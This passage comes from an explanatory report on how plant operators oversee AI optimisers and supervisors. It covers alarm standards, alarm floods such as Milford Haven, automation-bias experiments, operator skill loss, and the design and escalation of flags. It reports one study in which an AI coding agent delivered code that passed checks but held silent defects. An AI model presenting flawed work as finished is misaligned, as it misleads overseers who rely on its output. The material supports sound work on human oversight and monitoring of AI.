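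Alarms that pass the test get a priority. In a review called rationalisation, a team records each proposed alarm's priority, the consequence of not responding and what the operator should do. The priority usually depends on how bad the consequence is and how soon the operator must act. A drifting purity sensor that threatens $100,000 of product but leaves a day to respond might rate as medium, while loss of cooling water to the same reactor would rate as high. The supervisor's confidence should not set the priority by itself, because a possible failure in an AI that controls the process directly matters more than a certain failure in one that only gives advice nobody is following.

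The standards suggest that about 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. In a university thesis that compared two companies with the standards, Hills found that alarms had high priority five to six times as often as suggested, which would be more than a quarter of all alarms. The team that installs an AI supervisor may be tempted to add even more high-priority alarms.

### How many alarms can one operator handle?

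Besides ISA-18.2, the main documents plants use are the international standard IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their limits for one operator's console.

| Measure | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
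|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | About 2 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Below 1% | Up to 2.5% | Above 2.5% |
| Stale alarms (active for a day or so) | Fewer than 5 (ISA, IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | Up to 20 | More than 20 |

The limit of 20 alarms in ten minutes comes from EEMUA, and the target of 10 comes from ISA and IEC. The Safety Centre used the third edition of EEMUA 191. Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that a fourth edition replaced it in December 2024. The Safety Centre also used the 2016 ISA edition, which is still current. IEC revised its standard in 2022 but describes the technical changes as minor, so its limits have probably not changed.

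The target of one alarm per ten minutes, or 144 a day, assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. *Chemical Engineering* gives 12 an hour, or 288 a day, as the most an operator can manage over the long term. A plant with 3,000 alarms a day would have to remove nine out of ten to get down to 288. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) warns that meeting EEMUA's recommendations may require a tenfold cut in alarms.

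The three documents agree closely, but they are not independent. ISA considered EEMUA 191 when it wrote its standard, the first IEC version was developed from ISA's, and ISA used the IEC version as the starting point for its 2016 edition. Chemical Engineering adds that more research on human performance is still needed to validate the published targets. The targets are sensible working limits, but an operator who can handle 12 alarms an hour will not necessarily fail at 13.

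A single AI supervisor hardly affects these totals. With the more sensitive settings discussed earlier, it raises about 21 flags per 1,000 hours. But 50 deployed models with such supervisors would add about one flag an hour, when the target is six alarms an hour, and 200 would add about four. Flags may also take longer to deal with than the ten minutes the target assumes. If the operator needs 40 minutes to compare trends, order a sample and read the result, the flags from 50 models would take up about 42 minutes of every hour. AI assistants that predict alarms, like the one Honeywell is piloting, would add their own warnings to the same list.

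### 275 alarms in eleven minutes

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms reach an operator in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. One preceded the explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm had disturbed several units that morning, and the operators spent the next few hours trying to keep the plant running. Liquid hydrocarbons were flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid overflowed into the flare system, where about 20 tonnes escaped from a broken pipe and ignited.

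The Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) information sheet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000) reports that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they shared the alarms equally, each received about 125 in ten minutes, more than twelve times the threshold for an alarm flood. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms among the failings because it made the operators' response less effective. It also lists screens that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance, and the attempt to keep a unit running when it should have been shut down, so fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the accident.

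An AI supervisor could detect a fault like the false valve position by comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out. But the flag would have achieved little if it had appeared on the list of alarms after 275 others.

The supervisor's flags are also likely to coincide with alarm floods. A storm or a failed pump pushes the plant into conditions that weren't in the deployed model's training data, so there is good reason to flag the model just when the operator is busiest. *Alarm Management* (2022), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes two ways to reduce the load. State-based alarming changes alarm limits and priorities according to what the equipment is doing, so that a stopped pump doesn't raise an alarm for low flow. Flood suppression temporarily hides the alarms that engineers expect after a unit trips and shows only the most relevant ones.

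It is often better if the flag needs no response from the operator. Engineers can set the deployed model to hand over to its fallback whenever a defined upset begins, with a one-line message on the screen to report the handover. The plant loses little by this, because nobody is trying to raise production by half a per cent during an emergency, and the operator has one less system to doubt.

### What false alarms and misses do to people

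Operators comply with a warning system when they act on its warnings, and they rely on it when they attend to other work because it is silent. False alarms mostly weaken compliance, so an operator who has checked twenty flags and found nothing wrong may put off checking the next. Misses mostly weaken reliance. An operator who knows that the automated supervisor has overlooked failures will keep checking the purity trend in person, which leaves less time for other work.

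*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) compared the effects of misses and false alarms in experiments with student pilots, who steered a simulated aircraft while watching for traffic conflicts with the help of an imperfect automated alert. Systems prone to misses appeared to hurt performance, while a setting with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and steering. The paper concludes that a higher false-alarm rate is justified.

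The result gives only limited support for a sensitive AI supervisor, because plant failures are so rare. At the more sensitive of the two settings compared earlier, the reactor's detector produces about 400 false alarms for every miss, and nobody has shown that pilots or plant operators would tolerate that ratio. At the less sensitive setting it produces about three, which is much closer to the ratio in the experiment.

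Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), pooled earlier experiments to find how reliable an aid must be to help. People did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. This figure is easy to misuse because reliability here means the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including correct decisions not to raise a flag. By that measure the reactor's detector is 98% reliable at its more sensitive setting, although only 4.5% of its flags are true. A supervisor that never raised a flag would be right in 99.9% of hours but would detect no failures.

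The FAA, the American aviation regulator, had the same problem when it tried to decide what accuracy was acceptable for the Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The probe's accuracy could look very high or very low depending on the method of analysis. The agency therefore did its own meta-analysis of the reliability research to find out whether a valid criterion existed.

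People can also make poor use of an accurate aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged whether a signal was present, with or without an aid that gave a yes-or-no answer and an estimate of its certainty. The aid had a sensitivity (d′) of 3, meaning that its evidence for signals and for non-signals differed on average by three standard deviations. Such an aid is right about 93% of the time if it errs equally in both directions. The human-automation teams still performed poorly, close to the least efficient of the models used for comparison, and combined their information much less efficiently than pairs of people did. Participants gave the aid's advice too little weight, even though it came with an estimate of certainty.

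Laboratory participants know nothing about the plant and lose nothing if product is spoiled, so the effect may differ in size in control rooms. A plant can measure the effect by recording how often its operators act on true flags, how long they take, and how often they dismiss a flag that later proves correct.

### What a flag about a model must contain

Control Engineering recommends that an alarm include its priority, a possible root cause and a suggested response. For an ordinary alarm, much of this is obvious to a trained operator. "Reactor temperature high, 195 °C" identifies the equipment and the problem, and the reading on the screen confirms it. A flag about a model often contradicts the screen. If the display shows a normal purity of 99.2%, for example, the flag must give the operator a reason to distrust that reading.

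Suppose the cumulative-sum test trips at 10 a.m., 24 hours after the purity sensor began to drift. A badly designed supervisor might display this:

> AI-MON-07 HIGH. Anomaly score 5.25, limit 5.00. Model confidence degraded. Check system.

The operator would have to know what AI-MON-07 monitors, what the score measures and which system to check. Everything on the reactor screen looks normal, so the likely response is to acknowledge the message and carry on. A better flag would be:

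> The Reactor 1 purity optimiser may be acting on a false purity reading (medium priority, 10:00). The optimiser is in control and has raised the temperature set point from 180 to 181 °C since yesterday. The outlet purity sensor is suspect because it reads 99.2%, while the purity estimated from the temperature is 99.1%. A change in the catalyst could also explain the gap. The fallback is not active, but it will start automatically at 14:00 unless you decide otherwise. If the trend continues, product will fall below 99.0% in about 24 hours. An outlet sample should go to the laboratory now, and the set point should be returned to 180 °C if the result will not arrive by 14:00.

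The first line has to make sense alone, because an operator in the middle of an upset may read no further. It names the model by its job in the plant, not its software label. The line on what the model is doing now shows whether the error is already affecting the process. The same suspect sensor would be less urgent if the model only made recommendations and nobody had entered the latest one.

Confusion about whether the fallback is running can cause harm. An operator who does not know that the set point has already returned to 180 °C may lower it again and lose production. One who wrongly assumes the fallback is running may leave the faulty optimiser controlling the process all night.

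"Time left" must mean the time until the actual harm. A countdown to the reactor's 195 °C alarm would be worse than no countdown, because that alarm would never sound. The estimate also holds only if the drift continues at the same rate, so the flag includes that condition.

The line on the suspect sensor gives a reason for suspecting it and an alternative explanation. Automated supervisors can often detect only which measurements are inconsistent with each other, and that isn't enough evidence to declare the sensor faulty. If the catalyst has changed, recalibrating a sound sensor would create a new fault, so the instructions put the laboratory sample first.

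### Grouping and suppressing flags

One faulty instrument can produce many flags. If five deployed models read the same thermometer, their supervisors may all raise flags within a few minutes and use up half of the ten alarms an operator can receive before an alarm flood begins. The alarm system can combine them into one flag that names the thermometer and lists the five models. The combined flag may hide a second, unrelated fault, so it should sound again if a new suspected cause appears or the time left becomes much shorter.

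A flag can also switch on and off repeatedly as a score hovers around its limit, which engineers call chattering. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends the two usual filters, a delay and a deadband. With a deadband, the cumulative-sum flag might appear when the total reaches 5 and clear only when it falls below 3.

Operators can shelve an alarm, which hides it for a limited time. Shelving suits a flag that the operator understands and can do nothing more about, for instance while the laboratory analyses the sample. The time limit has to depend on the process. An eight-hour shelf would be harmless if the product had 24 hours left before going out of specification, but if it had only five, the flag would return three hours too late. The IEC standard covers the plant's records of shelved alarms and the review of alarms at shift change, when a hidden flag is easiest to forget.

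Engineers can also suppress a flag by design, using logic that hides it in certain plant states. For example, a flag about the optimiser is unnecessary while the reactor is being cleaned and the optimiser is off. The logic should check that the optimiser is disconnected before hiding the flag, because the supervisor is meant to catch cases where the optimiser is still running while the plant is in an unusual state.

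Once the fallback is in control and the operator has nothing to do, the flag no longer meets the definition of an alarm. The system can replace it with a maintenance order for the sensor and an unobtrusive line on the reactor display. Otherwise it stays on the console as a stale alarm, and the guidelines allow only a handful of those.

### Acknowledgement and the second person

When an operator acknowledges an alarm, the sound stops and the light changes from flashing to steady, then stays on until the reading returns to normal. IEC 62682 divides the operator's task into detecting a problem, diagnosing it and responding. An acknowledgement is evidence only that the operator has detected the problem. At Milford Haven the operators could have acknowledged all 275 alarms without learning that the valve was shut.

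For ordinary alarms, a return to normal is good evidence that the response worked. But a flag about a model can clear while the fault remains, for instance if an engineer recalibrates the digital twin to match the drifting purity sensor. A flag should therefore stay open until somebody records the cause or "no fault found". The supervisor's designers lack a history of true and false flags from the plant itself, and these records also provide one.

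The flag needs to appear in the operators' normal alarm list. An AI supervisor often comes from a different supplier than the control system and has its own dashboard, where its warnings can easily be left out of the plant's alarm priorities and counts. IEC 62682 covers all alarms that reach the operator through the control system. iTeh Standards' *April 2026 Update* (2026) describes a technical route into that system through a revised part of OPC UA, a common language for industrial software. The revised part defines how programs represent alarms and draws on both IEC 62682 and ISA-18.2.

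If nobody responds, the system should pass the flag to a second person. For the drifting sensor, it might call the shift supervisor after 15 minutes without an acknowledgement, and again after two hours if the operator has acknowledged the flag but not made a decision. That leaves two hours before the automatic fallback at 14:00. The second call has to include the full flag and what the operator has already done. It should also make clear who is now responsible, or each person may assume the other is dealing with the problem.

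The choice of second person matters as much as the timing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) repeats four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work. The person must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise the problem, be in a fit state to act, and want to do the job properly. A data scientist at home may understand the model but be unable to change the set point, while a shift supervisor can change it but may never have seen the optimiser fail. The flag could go to the shift supervisor, with the data scientist's number attached.

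Faas and colleagues also asked people who had just overseen an AI system what support they needed. Participants in four workshops had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of student tests. Many checked every answer one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear understanding of their responsibilities, insight into how the AI decides, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other overseers. Grading differs greatly from running a reactor, but the wish to consult a colleague supports letting an operator deliberately pass a flag to someone else before any timer expires.

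Two people can fail together, just as two detectors that share a thermometer can. In a plant upset, the operator and the shift supervisor are probably looking at the same flood of alarms, and a badly worded flag will be as unclear to one as to the other.

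## Can a person who rarely intervenes still catch a failure?

Even when a flag is clear, someone must be able to judge it, and the operator who receives it may not have had to correct the deployed model for months. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation itself makes such a person less able to step in. Her paper deals mainly with the process industries, and researchers still use it as a starting point.

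### Hard cases and no practice

The argument is that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of the operators' work as possible. The operators keep the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which often include handling abnormal conditions. They also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over a process requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and in few steps, while a novice makes it swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a novice. Operators usually take over when something is wrong with the process, which demands more skill than normal running. If the temperature starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy.

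Knowledge of the process fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by changing something and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, most of whom have now retired, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over immediately from an automatic system has no time to do this, and must make decisions with very little information.

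Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer was installed because it decides faster and weighs more factors. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and good control can hide a fault until late. In the reactor with the drifting purity sensor, the results look acceptable throughout.

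Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She gave reasons and examples but did not measure how much skill operators lose, or how quickly. She also wrote that an automatic alarm has to monitor the process, and an AI supervisor is such an alarm. But she then asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working. An operator who has learned to rely on the AI supervisor is unlikely to notice.

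### Two ways to miss a failure

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study people who look for rare events, separates how well somebody can tell a failure from normal running from how readily he or she decides to act. Suppose that the operator's impression of how odd the reactor looks varies from hour to hour, with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is 0 when the deployed model is working and d′, the operator's sensitivity, when it is failing. The operator investigates whenever the impression exceeds a response criterion c. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

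hit rate = Φ(d′ − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−c)

| Operator | d′ | c | Failures caught | Good hours with a needless check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive and ready to check | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Attentive but expects no failure | 2 | 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% |
| Inattentive but ready to check | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |

The second and third operators both miss many failures, but they need different help. A better display or better knowledge of the process would raise the inattentive operator's sensitivity. The operator who expects no failure can already tell a failure from normal operation and needs a reason to act on weaker evidence.

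Rare failures push people towards a high criterion. If p is the chance of a failure in a given hour, the best criterion is

c = d′/2 + ln(R)/d′, where R = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a needless check)/(saving from a catch)

With one failure per 1,000 hours, an operator with a d′ of 2 would be right most often by setting c at about 4.5, but would then catch fewer than one failure in a hundred. If a check costs $200 and prevents the whole loss from a failure that would otherwise cost $100,000, as in the reactor, the best criterion drops to about 1.3. The operator would then catch 74% of failures and check needlessly in 9% of good hours, or about once every 11 hours. A manager who complains about wasted laboratory samples pushes the operator back towards the higher criterion.

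Even when only 4.5% of flags are true, a failure is 45 times as likely after a flag as in an average hour, so the operator should investigate a flag on much weaker evidence than they would need without one. These figures assume that the operator's d′ (their ability to distinguish failures from normal operation) is stable and that their impressions follow a bell curve. Engineers can estimate the operator's hit and false-alarm rates in simulator exercises if some exercises contain no fault.

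### What the overseer needs

Faas and colleagues repeat four conditions for effective oversight from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists. Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight and say a person needs the following to do it: causal power (a means of intervening that works), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see the risk and how to reduce it), self-control (a fit state to act) and fitting intentions (the will to do the job properly).

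An operator who rarely intervenes still has causal power in principle, since they can switch the optimiser off, but loses some epistemic access in the ways Bainbridge described. Rare intervention also affects self-control, which for Sterz and colleagues includes the ability to keep paying attention. Their example is a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles in a job so dull that anybody's mind would wander. They class this as a failure of the conditions for oversight, so hiring a more diligent person would not fix it. They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make somebody morally responsible. On that view, a plant cannot fairly blame an operator for missing something on a screen that nobody could keep watching attentively.

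In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, the person takes control when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person recognises a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person overrides bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, reliably enough that the person and the AI do better together than either could alone. In the reactor, an automatic fallback can perform much of a handover, but somebody still has to work out whether the sensor or the catalyst has changed.

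Gaube and colleagues also separate real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which developers or other specialists review results over days or weeks and correct the system itself. An engineer comparing a month of laboratory samples may notice a drift of 0.1 percentage points a day more easily than an operator on a single shift. Their framework comes from discussions among researchers, so experiments are needed to measure how often people meet these conditions.

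### Following a wrong diagnosis

The closest laboratory evidence comes from a group in Berlin that used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system controls oxygen, pressure and other quantities automatically until a valve sticks or leaks, or a sensor fails. An alarm then sounds, and the participant has to identify the fault, order the right repair and keep the air safe during the minute the repair takes. An automated aid offers a diagnosis, which the participant can check by clicking on two to four readings and, for the hardest faults, also testing the system.

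Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students for several hours. A quarter then worked without an aid, and the rest used one of three versions. The first only gave a diagnosis, the second added a list of actions, and the third carried out the actions once the participant had confirmed them. All aided participants were told that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, then misdiagnosed the next.

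Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 (43%) accepted its wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 people without an aid misjudged the same fault. Seven of the 18 had skipped part of the check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings contradicted the aid.

People who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit, while those who missed it moved on as quickly as they had when the aid was right. This suggests that the second group looked at the readings without taking them in, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". In signal-detection terms, it looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a high criterion, because the contradiction never seems to have registered. In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation straight after the decision and asked what each person had checked and seen. The results suggest that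 some people check incompletely, some see the contradiction and discount it, and some look without taking it in. A log showing that the operator opened the right trend is therefore weak evidence that they really checked it.

The aid was still useful overall. While it was right, its users identified almost every fault, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. If 57% of users catch a wrong diagnosis, the aid improves total accuracy as long as it is wrong less than about a fifth of the time. But that calculation counts all mistakes equally, and the unusual fault that the aid gets wrong may matter most to a plant. People would probably also become more careful with an aid that failed so often.

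### What meeting a failure in training changes

In an earlier AutoCAMS study, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether people use the aid more carefully if it has failed them during training. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the participants in that study followed a wrong diagnosis, and that people who had never experienced a failure of the aid were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly.

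In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested the same idea with missed alarms. They told all participants that the aid could fail, but only half saw it miss faults in training, two out of ten. In the main session the aid handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alarm for the tenth. Of those who had only been told about failures, 80% did not notice the tenth fault before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. The second group had also looked at more readings while everything seemed normal, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

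When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared (22% and 18%). The untrained group had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the first difference is too large for chance to explain easily.

Training on missed alarms did not make people more sceptical of the aid's diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 74% of participants followed it, with almost equal numbers from each group. Most had not checked every relevant reading. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but not watch more closely when no alarm was active. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function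 that failed. An operator who has practised only with missed flags may therefore still accept a flag that identifies the wrong sensor.

The share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 74% across these studies, although the task was much the same, so an engineer could not rely on any one of these figures for a real control room. Most participants were students with a few hours of training, but experience may not protect professionals. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found poor monitoring and automation bias in both experts and novices. It also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That conclusion fits the results for diagnoses better than those for missed alarms.

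### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people lose skill and attention as automation takes over, a plant might do better to use a system that only gives advice. Researchers describe this choice in terms of the degree of automation, which rises as a system moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and as it does more of the work at each stage. An adviser has a lower degree of automation than an optimiser. A direct controller has a higher degree than an optimiser only if it also takes over more of the decisions.

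The AutoCAMS results are mixed. People using the version of the aid that carried out the repairs benefited most while it worked. They accepted diagnoses faster, in about 21 seconds compared with 28, and skipped more of the check for the most complex faults. When the aid was withdrawn, they were no better at stabilising the system by hand than at the start, while users of the other two versions had improved with practice. But they did not follow the wrong diagnosis more often (five of the 14 did, compared with six and seven in the other groups), although a considerable difference could go undetected in groups this small.

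Earlier studies also disagreed. In one that Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft, and wrong information harmed their performance more when the aid also recommended a response than when it only identified the type of icing. In another, some participants had an aid that acted by itself unless they vetoed it. They coped better than the others after the aid failed, apparently because they had spent longer checking its diagnoses. However, the veto gave them a fixed period for checking that the others did not have.

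Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They found that a higher degree of automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it also reduced people's awareness of the situation and harmed performance when the automation failed. The harm seemed most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. An AI that recommends a set point is already selecting an action, even if a person has to enter the number.

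Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the trade-off did not appear in realistic control-room studies, where licensed nuclear operators worked in a full simulator. Professional crews have procedures, colleagues and years of training that students lack, so results from simple tasks may not apply to them. Wickens, Onnasch and others answered that the nuclear data were not a proper test, partly because the study lacked a measure of routine performance and may have had too few participants to detect the effect. A small study that finds no trade-off is weak evidence that none exists, but most of the evidence for the trade-off comes from settings unlike a control room. This dispute gives a plant reason to test how its own crews respond when the AI is wrong, rather than assume that requiring a person to press "accept" makes failures easier to catch.

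### Good advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) used a task much closer to the invented reactor. Their simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. All 47 participants had an overview of the plant, an alarm list and on-screen procedures. About half also had an AI adviser that predicted failures, named the likely cause, displayed a shortened procedure and suggested an exact value for a controller that the participant set by hand. The value came from a model trained by reinforcement learning. In a simple form of automated supervision, the adviser displayed the value only if it fell within a range calculated by a separate model built on expert knowledge.

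Each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes:

- The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank fails, and the participant has to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply fails. The participant has to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump power so that the pressure falls less quickly in the meantime.
- A temperature control fails in the heat-recovery section, and adjusting the cooling water doesn't help. The participant calls a supervisor, who sends a field operator, and has to keep the reactor from overheating during a surge of alarms.

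The group with the adviser reacted and recovered faster, followed the prescribed actions more accurately, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But the two groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant, with nearly the same consequences. The group without the adviser scored higher on overall performance, a measure based on how well they stabilised the system. During the surge of alarms, participants with the adviser found it hard to follow its values precisely.

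The adviser's effect on people's awareness of the situation is unclear, because the study's abstract reports an increase but its results describe lower scores with the adviser. The reported group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to one more than the stated total. Eye tracking showed that during critical alarms, participants with the adviser generally looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures. Some relied entirely on the suggestions, some ignored them and followed the procedures, and some used the procedures to check them.

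Participants who departed further from the suggested values took longer to recover. Abbas and colleagues treated those values as optimal, and all three scenarios involved a fault in the plant, not in the adviser. An operator who closely follows advice appears skilled when the advice is always good, but an operator with the same habit would raise the reactor's set point by a degree a day while the purity sensor drifted. The experiment shows some benefits of a working adviser but not whether its users would notice one that had failed. A fourth scenario in the same simulator, with a plausible but wrong suggested value, would test that.

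### Confident and wrong

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested what people do when an AI's work looks finished but is wrong. They asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent, a program that writes and changes code on request. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two. In the other two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

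Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%), although in 65 cases they went beyond the required check, such as by running an example or asking the agent to look again. They tested something that mattered to the task in 40 cases, produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35, recognised the problem in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed the remaining two of the 28 by less targeted means.

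In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would never reveal this error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Asking the same agent to "check the code" was often no better than rerunning the example. Similarly, the language-model judge in the acetone plant did little to improve the agent's decisions.

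Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had caught the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, and were only slightly more confident when they had fixed it. Time was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes for fixed defects and 5.8 for missed ones. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no apparent difference. This supports Bainbridge's view that supervision depends on knowing the underlying work, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

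A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is based on only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

The 39% figure can't be applied to plants. Operators have some advantages over the study's participants, since they train for their process and have independent instruments, written procedures and colleagues, while several participants felt that little was at stake. But participants had far more reason to expect trouble than an operator whose model fails once in 1,000 hours, because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect and another third a visible one. A reactor also keeps changing while an operator examines it, unlike the programs in the study.

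The way the checks failed is more likely to carry over to industrial plants. A purity reading of 99.2% is like a passed check, because it is true in a limited sense but does not test the assumption that has failed. An operator who looks at the same display again makes another generic check, whereas a laboratory sample would test the sensor itself. Managers who want to know whether operators are overseeing a model should therefore ask what evidence the operators used rather than how sure they were.

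### Drills, manual running and staffing

The AutoCAMS experiments provide the most direct evidence for drills and suggest that operators should practise with each kind of failure. For the reactor, one exercise could contain a drift that the AI supervisor never flags. In another, the supervisor could flag a purity sensor fault when the catalyst has changed. A third should contain no fault, so that trainers can measure false alarms. The experiments tested people within a day or so of training, so they do not show how long the benefit lasts. A plant would have to repeat the tests after several months to find out.

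Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators needed a realistic one to learn fast and accurate responses. No simulator can include faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. She called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. In the reactor, one such strategy would be to look for a measurement that does not depend on the suspect sensor.

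She also suggested, without testing the idea, that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. The AutoCAMS results give this some support, since only the people whose aid carried out the actions failed to improve at manual control. The most useful practice depends on which tasks the fallback leaves to operators. If conventional controllers take over the reactor automatically, an operator gains little from moving the cooling valve by hand. It would be more useful to spend a few hours choosing the set point from laboratory results and temperature trends, and at a cautious 180 °C this would put little product at risk.

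Injecting faults into the live system is more doubtful. More frequent failures would encourage operators to lower their criterion for reporting one, but Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a computer that fails more often. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the aid as well. It would be safer to replay recorded plant data with an injected fault on a training screen, separate from the live controls. But the operators would know it was an exercise, so they would probably score better than on an ordinary night.

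Software might also watch for signs that the operator has stopped paying attention. Abbas and colleagues propose a model that uses plant and interface records to predict whether a person will cope with an upset, and offers to automate part of the response if it predicts they won't. But in the coding study, people who fixed a silent defect spent a larger share of the time not typing, and heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish success from failure. A system that treated inactivity as inattention might therefore interrupt an operator who was concentrating on the problem.

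Staffing changes have the least direct evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, so giving an operator fewer duties should help more than telling the operator to concentrate. Adding a second person is less certain to work, because the same review found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. The second person would help most by starting from different evidence, for example by estimating the purity from the temperature before seeing the sensor reading or hearing the first operator's opinion. Overlapping shifts by 15 to 30 minutes would also give the incoming operator time to learn the state of the plant, which manual operators used to come in early to do.

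## What can be explained to an operator, and in what form?

An operator who doubts a model gains little by looking at the same display again. An explanation can lead the operator to better evidence, but only if it answers the operator's question. Researchers designed many common explanation methods for people who build models, and the output can be hard to use in a control room.

### The process, the model and the flag

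When the AI supervisor flags the purity sensor, 24 hours after it began to drift, three things may need explaining:

- The state of the process. The reactor is at 181 °C, and the true purity is probably about 99.1%, not the 99.2% on the screen.
- The action of the deployed model. The optimiser raised the set point by one degree because the purity reading left room for it.
- The reason for the flag. The purity reading has stayed above the estimate from the temperature for most of a day.

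The account of the optimiser's action is accurate, and it would reassure an operator who saw nothing else. An explanation of the model traces its output back to its inputs, and here the fault is in an input. The reason for the flag casts doubt on the sensor but does not show whether the product is still good enough to sell. Operators can easily mistake one of these for another if the screen labels any of them only "explanation".

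Tan, Schmidt and colleagues, most of them at ABB, describe a tool called Augmented Operator that they tested on data from Draugen, a Norwegian oil platform run by OKEA. They designed it around five questions that operators ask: whether anything is wrong, why, what they can do about it, whether that will work, and whether the problem has happened before. All five are about the process, but the reactor's operator also needs to know whether the AI that adjusts the set point is still using reliable information.

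### Which reading is to blame?

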